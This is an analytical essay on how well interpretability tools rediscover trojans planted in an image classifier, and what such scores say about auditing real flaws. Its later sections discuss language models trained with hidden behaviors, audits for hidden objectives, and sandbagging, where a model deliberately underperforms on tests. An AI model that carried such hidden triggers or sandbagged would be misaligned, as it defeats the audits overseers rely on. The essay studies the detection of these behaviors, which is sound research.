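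Besides sabotage, the last case includes what Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. Two networks trained on the same photographs will probably share these shortcuts, so a method that detects only differences between the networks would miss them, even though they are the flaws that most models are likely to have.

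Identifying a model with a hidden behavior isn't easy even with a clean copy for comparison. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), a study of auditing games with pairs of models, reports that methods using adversarial attacks identified the model with the hidden behavior every time, but with the help of hints. Other techniques gave more varied results.

### Results since the competition

A literature search found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that tests a new method on this network or its trojans, though one may exist. The 2026 report by Reese and colleagues includes these trojans, but it reuses FEUD's scores from the 2024 competition.

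Newer work on trojans mostly uses other test sets and addresses a different question. Mirzaei (2025), in *DISTIL*, reconstructs triggers with a diffusion model and, unlike earlier methods of this type, does not need clean training data. The main results measure how accurately the reconstructed triggers separate trojaned models from clean ones. Mirzaei reports accuracy up to 7.1% higher than that of other methods on the BackdoorBench collection. Casper and colleagues had recommended BackdoorBench for studying features that people can't interpret, so a good score there is little evidence of whether a person would recognize a trigger such as a fork.

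*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) likewise tests its detector on eight established attacks. Some slightly warp the whole picture or overlay a faint reflection, and the triggers are hard to see even in examples chosen for their visibility.

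## Why generator-based synthesis did comparatively well

Three of the four best tools in the 2023 survey, RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE, rely on the image generator BigGAN, and a modified version of RFLA-Gen won the 2024 competition. The leading explanation is that a generator supplies a useful image prior, a built-in tendency to produce some kinds of image rather than others. The argument goes like this:

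1. Many different images can make the network output "cicada".
2. Most of them look like noise to a person. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) got what they call a rubbish example when they maximized a network's "bell pepper" output with no prior.
3. A generator trained on photographs mostly draws things that look like objects, so a search inside it avoids most of the noise.
4. Eight of the twelve triggers are recognizable objects, so a search limited to object-like images has a better chance of producing something that people will correctly name.

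Casper gave Filan much the same explanation on AXRP. He said the better synthesis tools are usually better because of their priors, and that starting from a pretrained generative model usually works much better than building a feature from scratch.

Leaving lucky guesses aside, the chance that a person identifies the trigger is the product of two probabilities:

P(identified) = P(the images show something nameable) × P(it is the trigger, given that it is nameable)

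A generator should raise the first probability. It could raise or lower the second.

### Tools that differ in few respects

Four of the nine tools can be compared in two pairs. The Fourier and CPPN visualizations both maximize the target neuron's output and differ mainly in how they represent the image. The adversarial patch and RFLA-Perturb share an attack objective, but the patch method adjusts pixels while RFLA-Perturb adjusts BigGAN's activations. The table gives their average identification rates in percent.

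| | Whole picture | Patch inside photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker prior | Fourier: 11.8 | Adversarial patch: 30.3 |
| Stronger prior | CPPN: 37.4 | RFLA-Perturb: 47.5 |

The tool with the stronger prior did better in both comparisons, by 25.6 points for whole pictures and 17.2 points for patches. If the twelve trojans were a random sample, the standard errors of these gaps would be about 11 and 12 points. The evidence that a stronger prior helps is therefore fairly good for whole pictures but weak for patches, the comparison that includes the generator.

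The generator's advantage over pixel patches also comes from just three trojans. RFLA-Perturb led by 60 points on the apple, 96 on the sandwich and 55 on the donut, while the pixel patches were very slightly ahead on the other nine combined.

The CPPN method reached the top group without a learned generator. A CPPN isn't trained on photographs, but its smoothness was apparently enough to produce readable images for several triggers where the Fourier images were unreadable. It did best on the smiley, fork, clownfish, green star and apple, most of which have bold outlines, and poorly on the sandwich. This suggests that each prior helps with the triggers it can easily produce, although the CPPN method scored only 4% on the donut, a plain ring.

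More realism doesn't always help, either. *Feature Visualization* arranges priors on a spectrum from unconstrained optimization to real examples from a dataset. SNAFUE is close to the real-example end because it shows people actual photographs, yet it averaged 39%, below RFLA-Perturb. People can easily name what is in a photograph, but the search still has to pick the right one. In a different task, natural images explained CNN activations better than feature visualizations did (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than Feature Visualizations*).

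Casper and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by optimizing pixels directly instead of using RFLA's generator, while keeping RFLA's disguise terms. However, they didn't test whether people could name what was in the patches.

### Searching inside photographs

The advantage may instead come from working inside photographs. In the table, tools that do this beat those that make a whole picture by 18.5 points with a weaker prior and 10.1 with a stronger one, with standard errors of 8 to 10 points. This is plausible because a whole-picture search for "cicada" can draw a cicada instead of the trojan's trigger.

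Working inside photographs is neither sufficient nor necessary for a good result, since TABOR does so and averaged 18%, while CPPN visualization did comparatively well without it. RFLA-Perturb uses a generator and also works inside photographs, and the survey results don't show how much each contributed. Comparing the table's rows or columns doesn't cleanly isolate either factor, because a CPPN and a GAN are very different priors.

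### Familiar objects

BigGAN was trained on ImageNet, so it may have done well because the triggers resemble its training images. Several triggers match ImageNet classes, which include strawberry, jaguar, two species of elephant, and anemone fish, another name for clownfish.

This direct overlap doesn't seem to have helped much. On the strawberry and clownfish, the three generator-based tools averaged 43%, compared with 52% for pixel patches. On the smiley and the green star, which are not ImageNet classes, they averaged 37%, compared with 45% for pixel patches. The generator-based tools were behind by about the same amount in both cases.

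Near matches are harder to rule out. Casper and colleagues kept the natural-feature triggers out of ImageNet's class list, but the list still contains close relatives of three of them: Granny Smith apples for the apple, cheeseburgers and hot dogs for the sandwich, and bagels for the donut. Those three triggers account for RFLA-Perturb's entire lead over pixel patches. The fork has no close relative in the list, and pixel patches did almost as well on it as RFLA-Perturb (90% against 98%).

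The RFLA-Gen2 team's guesses in the competition also hint at a bias toward ImageNet classes. For the secret triggers "spoon" and "potted plant", the team guessed "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", both ImageNet classes. But the team also found the carrot, which is not an ImageNet class, so the generator can produce objects outside those classes.

A generator's prior helps when it makes the trigger likely. A generator trained only on faces, for example, would probably have done badly with sandwich triggers. Whether generators make better tools in general depends on how often an unknown flaw involves something the generator has learned to generate.

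### Tuning and authorship

Casper's team gave some tools more attention than others, retuning TABOR but using off-the-shelf code for feature visualization. They reported blank images from failed runs only for inner neurons, so such failures probably don't explain why Fourier visualization of the target neuron did so badly.

A gap between two tools in the trojan survey could partly reflect how well each tool's settings were chosen, since a single setting can change the results substantially. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) ran Fourier visualization on an ordinary ResNet50 at two resolutions. The network assigned 21.3% of the 224-pixel images to the intended class, but only 3.4% of the 1,024-pixel images.

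Authorship may also have favored the generator-based tools. Casper helped devise RFLA, and all three tools come from his teams. The RFLA paper already mentions plans for a benchmark in which people rediscover trojans. Researchers generally know how to get good results from their own method, and a benchmark with recognizable triggers suits a method designed to make recognizable features.

Still, the test doesn't appear to have been rigged in favor of Casper's team. CPPN visualization, which came from other researchers, reached the top group, while the two variants that Casper's team introduced with the benchmark scored below the older RFLA-Perturb. An outside team then set the record with RFLA-Gen2. That result supports the generator-based approach, but it doesn't rule out that tuning made a difference, because the outside team started from Casper's existing work and did not put the same effort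 into a pixel-based rival.

### What a strong prior costs

A generator can draw a clear object that is not what the network responds to. RFLA-Gen's images for the fork trojan seem to be an example. Casper told Filan that they resembled a pile of spaghetti in front of a grey background, with stripes like the tines of a fork. Participants chose "bowl", and only 1% chose "fork". Casper thought he would have answered "fork" because he knows that stripes tend to excite feature detectors, though he said he might be speculating too much. If he is right, the images contained a trace of the trigger, but the generator also drew something easier to name.

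*Feature Visualization* identifies the general problem: with a learned prior, it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. This also changes how much a clear image is worth as evidence. Suppose an auditor doesn't know whether a network has an object trigger, and two tools produce clear objects with these invented probabilities:

| | Trigger is an object | No object trigger | Ratio |
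|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Weak prior | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 |

The tool with the strong prior shows a clear object nearly every time, so seeing one is almost no evidence of a trigger. The other tool usually doesn't show a clear object, but when it does, the odds of an object trigger increase 15-fold. The survey could not measure this drawback of a strong prior, because every set of images came from a network with a trojan and the right answer was always among the options.

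Identification rates of 5% or lower, well below guessing, can give a rough idea of whether a tool misled people about which object was the trigger. Generator-based tools had 7 such rates out of 36, compared with 19 out of 72 for the other six tools. So there is no sign that the generators misled people more often, although noise can also resemble a wrong option, and the published rates don't distinguish that from a misleading image.

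Casper described another drawback on AXRP. The more a prior restricts the search, the less the tool can reveal about a network's behavior on unusual inputs, and learning about that behavior is the main reason to synthesize features. A generator trained on a dataset might not be much better for this purpose than the dataset itself.

### The case for weak priors

Tagade and Rumbelow gave Prototype Generation a weak prior to avoid adding details that the network never learned. They also wanted to answer critics who distrust feature visualization because its images activate a network's inner layers in unnatural ways. In the competition report, Casper and colleagues suggest that the method's very weak prior may make it particularly suitable for uncommon features.

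The two competition entries that used image generators did best with crowdworkers, but their advantage mostly disappeared when developers interpreted their own results. Prototype Generation found as many secret triggers without a generator as FEUD did with its diffusion model. RFLA-Gen2 found one more, but it also used a clean network. SNAFUE, which uses real photographs, found the fewest, and its wrong guesses were all recognizable things.

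A strong prior may therefore matter most when the person looking at the images knows nothing about the tool or the network. The competition can't establish this, because only one team used each method and there were only four secret triggers.

### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the prior. An experiment that did would use one objective, such as the patch objective that RFLA shares with pixel patches, and change only what the search adjusts: pixels, Fourier waves, a CPPN's weights, or a generator's activations. Every version would get the same computing budget, the same number of tuning attempts on separate practice trojans, and the same rule for choosing which images to show. People would then try to name the trigger.

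Comparing two generators trained on different sets of images would show how much it matters whether the training images resemble the trigger. Testing both on a network without a trojan would measure how often each generator's prior leads people to name an object anyway.

The experiment would need more trojans. The difference between RFLA-Perturb and pixel patches varied from trojan to trojan with a standard deviation of 41 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 17 points at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

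(2.8 × 41 / 17)² ≈ 46 trojans

A literature search found no human study from 2025 or 2026 that did this on trojaned networks, though one may exist. The closest study is by Görgün and colleagues, who tested several kinds of feature visualization on a ResNet50 without trojans. They compared Fourier visualization with MACO using the same settings, so only the prior changed. MACO works like Fourier visualization, but it fixes the strength of each wave at the level typical of real images and lets the search adjust only how the waves line up.

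In this part of the study, 42 people used the images to predict how changes to a picture, such as covering part of it, would affect a neuron. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Class neurons | Inner neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 90.5 | 87.3 |
| MACO | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| DeepInversion | 100 | Not tested |
| VITAL | 100 | 95.2 |

The design implies about 42 answers per method for class neurons and 126 for inner neurons. MACO then beat Fourier by only one answer on class neurons and two on inner neurons, so the study found no clear benefit from the stronger prior. Scores were also so high that a benefit would have been hard to detect.

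Fourier images scored high on this task even though they were useless for finding trojans. The two tasks differ a lot, but the contrast suggests that a Fourier image can show people something about what a neuron normally detects without showing a trigger the neuron has also learned.

VITAL, the team's own method, did best, but it changes both the objective and the prior. It adjusts an image until activations in several layers have the same distribution as those for 50 real reference images, instead of maximizing a neuron's activation. In another part of the study, 58 people rated images and described some of them in their own words. Their descriptions were much closer to the true class for VITAL's images than for MACO's or DeepInversion's.

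Those reference images would be a problem for someone looking for a trojan. If they are ordinary photographs of cicadas, matching them will tend to produce a cicada without the fork. Görgün's team showed how strongly the references affect the result by adding 20 pictures from other classes to the set. CLIP then recognized the intended class in 47% of the generated images, down from 67%, but the network under study still assigned more than 99% of them to that class. The network's classification is therefore weak evidence of whether an image shows what the network learned or what the references contained.

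Görgün's team considers diffusion models a promising way to make visualizations more realistic, but warns that they can add their own artifacts. *ProDG* (2026) uses the image generator FLUX to make typical examples of what a frozen classifier has learned, without access to its training data. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualizes features inside a diffusion model, starting each search from an image the model generated. The researchers compare these visualizations with dataset examples qualitatively because they see no accepted measure of how well people can interpret such images.

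## What a score on planted trojans shows about a tool

Even a perfect comparison of priors would only show which tools are best at finding planted triggers. Most people who might use these tools want to find flaws that nobody planted. Casper and colleagues connect the two tasks with an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. To discover a planted trigger, a user needs a correct claim about how the network treats inputs that are missing from the user's data.
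2. To discover a natural flaw that testing has missed, a user needs the same kind of claim.
3. The two tasks are similar enough that a tool that helps with one will usually help with the other.
4. So success on trojans is evidence that a tool is useful in practice, and failure is evidence that it isn't.

They argue that finding trojans is like finding bugs that a test set doesn't reveal. They say much less about whether the two tasks are similar enough for a tool's score on trojans to indicate how well it finds such bugs, and most of the doubts are about this.

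### Flaws outside the user's data

The argument applies well to the smiley trojan, because a user can learn about the smiley from a tool that reveals it but not from any ImageNet photograph. It doesn't apply to the attribution scores, because the team gave the attribution tools pictures that already contained the trigger.

The survey participants never had to make a claim about the network either. They said that some pictures looked like a fork, and the team supplied the claim that forks make this network output "cicada".

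Natural flaws vary more in whether the test data reveal them. In his interview with Filan, Casper gave the example of an ImageNet network that learns to associate tennis balls with dogs. Training photographs of a ball usually include a dog too, so the label "dog" is correct and the flaw doesn't show. The error appears when a photograph shows a ball without a dog. If the test set contains hardly any such photographs, the user needs a claim about missing inputs, as the argument assumes. If it contains plenty, the user can find the flaw without a synthesis tool by looking through the pictures that the network wrongly labels as dogs.

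Casper also compared trojans to the worry that an advanced AI system might behave well throughout training and testing, then badly when it meets some rare cue. He considered the differences mostly practical, but at least one of them is large. Every tool in the benchmark received the target class, and nobody can tell a tool which bad behavior to search for if the system has never shown it. Casper thought synthesis tools were probably too limited to find the most insidious failures, because their searches aren't exhaustive.

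### If planted flaws are easier to find

Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trojan tends to create a strong association between trigger and output, so finding trojans may be much easier than real debugging. This affects success and failure differently. Let *a* be the share of practically useful tools that pass the trojan test, and *b* the share of useless tools that pass it. A pass multiplies the odds that a tool is useful by *a*/*b*, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). With invented numbers:

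| Trojans compared with real flaws | Useful tools that pass | Useless tools that pass | Odds after a pass | Odds after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, only easier | 95% | 50% | × 1.9 | × 0.1 |
| Partly different task | 50% | 25% | × 2 | × 0.67 |

If finding planted trojans is an easier version of the task a tool faces in practice, a tool that misses a strong association is unlikely to find a weak one. Failure is then strong evidence against the tool, while success is only weak evidence for it. But if the two tasks partly differ, a good tool may fail for reasons that don't matter in practice, so failure is only weak evidence against it.

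Casper's team writes that it is unclear how far failure should count as strong evidence against a tool. Their reasons include the limits of their survey and the inability of three types of trojan to cover every feature that could cause a failure. They also cite the strength of the associations, but missing a strong association is stronger evidence against a tool, not weaker. Their caution therefore has to rest on the trojans being a different task from the user's, or a noisy one. The style trojans show why this caution is reasonable, since failing on jellybean textures is weak evidence against a tool for a user who is worried about objects.

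The planted associations may not all be unusually strong. The fork trojan works on 31% of pictures. Natural patches made an ordinary network label bees as flies almost as often, about 25% of the time, though nobody had planted that flaw. People also identified the weak object trojans more often than the strong style trojans, so a trojan's success rate is a poor guide to how easy its trigger is to find.

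### Evidence from modified language models

Researchers now run similar tests on "model organisms", language models trained to have a hidden behavior. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 of them. The researchers compared each model's internal activations with those of the original model on seemingly unrelated text, and the differences alone revealed the subject of the finetuning. They concluded that these traces are artificially stronger than those left by realistic training, and recommended mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the finetuning data.

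Casper's network trained mostly on unrelated data, since by the published rates only about 1 training picture in 190 carried one of the twelve trojans. But the network learned the trojans in two late passes over the data, after it had learned everything else. If this left unusual traces, the competition entries that compared the network with a clean copy were the most likely to benefit.

The training method used to plant a behavior affects how well interpretability tools recover it, even when models express the behavior equally often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 small language models with three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military. They used seven training methods, tuned so that models with the same quirk expressed it at similar rates, and then tried to recover the quirks with four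 interpretability techniques.

How easily they succeeded still varied greatly with the training method, the quirk and the underlying model. Quirks were often harder to find when the team worked them into one of the model's original training stages instead of adding them afterward. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. So the similar success rates for forks and for bees don't show that the two flaws are equally easy to find. Casper's team planted each type of trojan in only one way and tested synthesis tools on a single network, so nobody knows how much the planting method affected the scores.

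Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, came closer to testing whether success carries over to natural flaws. Their program, CHIVE, looks for odd behavior in a language model's ordinary answers and then edits the prompt to find the cause. This gives researchers known answers without planting anything. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a small programming function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 answers. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30.

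They then gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. An edit counted as changing the behavior if its rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. All three tools had helped auditors find planted behaviors in earlier work. None of them improved the predictions on either of two models, with agents from three companies. The tools' output usually described both the feature and the behavior, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. For one tool, such an explicit statement appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

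This result counts against generalizing from planted flaws to natural ones, but the task had also changed. In the earlier audits, the auditor had to discover an unknown behavior. Here the agent already knew the behavior and a possible cause, and could read the whole conversation, so a tool had less to add. The tools were also quite unlike feature synthesis, and no people took part. A similar experiment on image classifiers would start with odd labels from an ordinary network and edit the photographs to find their cause.

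Reese and colleagues are somewhat more encouraging about flaws that a model learned by itself. They report that some methods developed to find trojans can also help find and fix such flaws. But they also found that a technique that works for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often fails for another, such as language processing. A good score on Casper's classifier is therefore weak evidence about language models.

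### From the survey to an audit

An audit involves several steps that the survey left out.

| Step | In the survey | In an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Suspecting a flaw | Every trojan question had one | There may be no sign of one |
| Finding the affected class | The tools received the target class | The auditor has to search for it |
| Describing the trigger | Participants chose from eight options | The auditor has to find the words |
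| Confirming it | The team already knew the answer | The auditor has to test the network |

The search for the affected class can produce many false leads. The network contains sixteen trojans, including the four secret ones, each with a different target class. Suppose an auditor runs a tool on all 1,000 classes and sees an odd, nameable object for half of the sixteen target classes and a tenth of the other 984. The auditor then has 8 real leads and about 98 false ones.

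This is manageable because the auditor can test each suspected object by pasting a photograph of it into 50 pictures and counting how often the label changes. The whole check takes about 5,300 runs of the network, which is a small job for a computer. It is harder to check a texture that covers the whole picture, or a trigger that works only on pictures from one source class.

Some of the 98 might also be genuine flaws that nobody planted, like the orange cars that an ordinary network misclassified as fiddler crabs. The survey could not give credit for finding these. If a tool's images for "cicada" had shown a natural flaw instead of a fork, a participant who recognized it would have had no correct option.

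Filan also suggested that people who understand how a tool works might read its images better. Casper agreed and said the paper should have listed this as a limitation. He had informally shown a few examples to colleagues, who typically got about two out of four right, and he thought the survey results were "a probable floor". That is plausible for experts answering the same questions, but the results may not be a floor for an audit, where experts would have neither the list of options nor the target class. The competition's developers had no list when they guessed the secret triggers, but they knew the target classes.

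Human audits of language models come closer to the real task. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. Three found it, using interpretability tools, attacks on the model's behavior and analysis of its training data. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) covers a harder case, in which models may deliberately underperform on tests. Only one team examined the study's ten models without knowing which had this behavior, and the blind test couldn't be repeated, so the researchers could not estimate detection rates. Several techniques looked promising only after the researchers knew which models were underperforming, which they warn is weak evidence that the techniques would have worked blind. At the end of 2025 the researchers considered people better at detection than automated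 auditing agents, though AI models have improved a lot since then.

### Tools meant for other jobs

A low score is a fair criticism of a tool only if the test resembles the tool's intended use. Casper told Filan that attribution maps might help settle questions of accountability. If someone claims that an AI system rejected their job application because of their race, a court may want to know which features the decision relied on. The court already has the application, so it doesn't matter that a map can't find unknown flaws. Filan found the argument for using these tools in legal cases a bit tenuous.

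The attribution test is fairly close to that use, however. It measured how well maps identified the pixels that mattered in a particular picture, where the correct answer was known. A map can overlap poorly with the trigger and still be useful, but one that highlights the wrong object altogether would be as misleading in court as in debugging.

The test is less fair to visualizations of inner neurons, which are meant to show what each neuron responds to. Visualizing ten neurons, chosen by their effect on ordinary photographs, didn't reveal the triggers. Casper and colleagues suggest from these poor results that it is difficult to learn about a model's overall behavior by studying only certain neurons, but that conclusion is broader than their experiment supports. The benchmark also leaves out tools for editing a model or reconstructing its algorithm. Casper's team thinks these tools need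 their own benchmarks and that no single benchmark should be used to judge all interpretability tools.

### The engineering case and its critics

Casper supports such tests because he sees AI safety as an engineering problem at its core, a view he set out in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (scasper, 2023). He argued there that a large gap separates interpretability research from engineering applications, and suggested that research meant to make powerful AI systems safe should be producing more tools that help in the real world. He accepted that exploratory work is necessary, but told Filan that it is hard to know whether such work has achieved anything until someone applies it, whereas a benchmark gives a signal sooner, even if a muddled one. He had in mind image classification and reinforcement learning, where researchers made rapid progress by competing on shared benchmarks.

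Several interpretability researchers replied to the post. Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, said a lack of useful tools needn't be worrying if researchers have a clear plan but its other parts don't exist yet. He was more worried about people working from a rough sense that their research must help somehow, which he thought was common and could lead to very poorly directed work. Casper found the first explanation plausible but knew of no such plan that anyone had worked out.

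Neel Nanda gave the example of superposition, in which language models seem to store many concepts in overlapping patterns across the same neurons. He considered understanding it an important step toward working out how these models compute their answers. Another researcher, posting as LawrenceC, added that superposition almost entirely blocks the standard approach.

Casper's team suggested that inner-neuron visualization failed partly because networks spread a feature over many neurons, which is called superposition. If so, the low score shows that the tool didn't work in 2023, but not that research on inner neurons was a mistake. Researchers might have to solve superposition before any tool based on this research could score well.

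A commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a related critique, went further and called it wrong to judge new science by the uses people can foresee, since nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before knowing what it was. This is a good reason to fund basic research, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose a tool for auditing a network now. A contributor to *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* took the middle position that research should either show growing success at some task or have a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful.

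Nanda's view has since moved closer to Casper's. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast in July 2025, reports that Nanda had stopped hoping to reverse-engineer AI models completely and now saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. Responding to Marks and colleagues, Nanda called auditing games one of the best ways so far to test how useful different techniques are. Those games use planted behaviors too, but the auditors have to work out what the behavior is.
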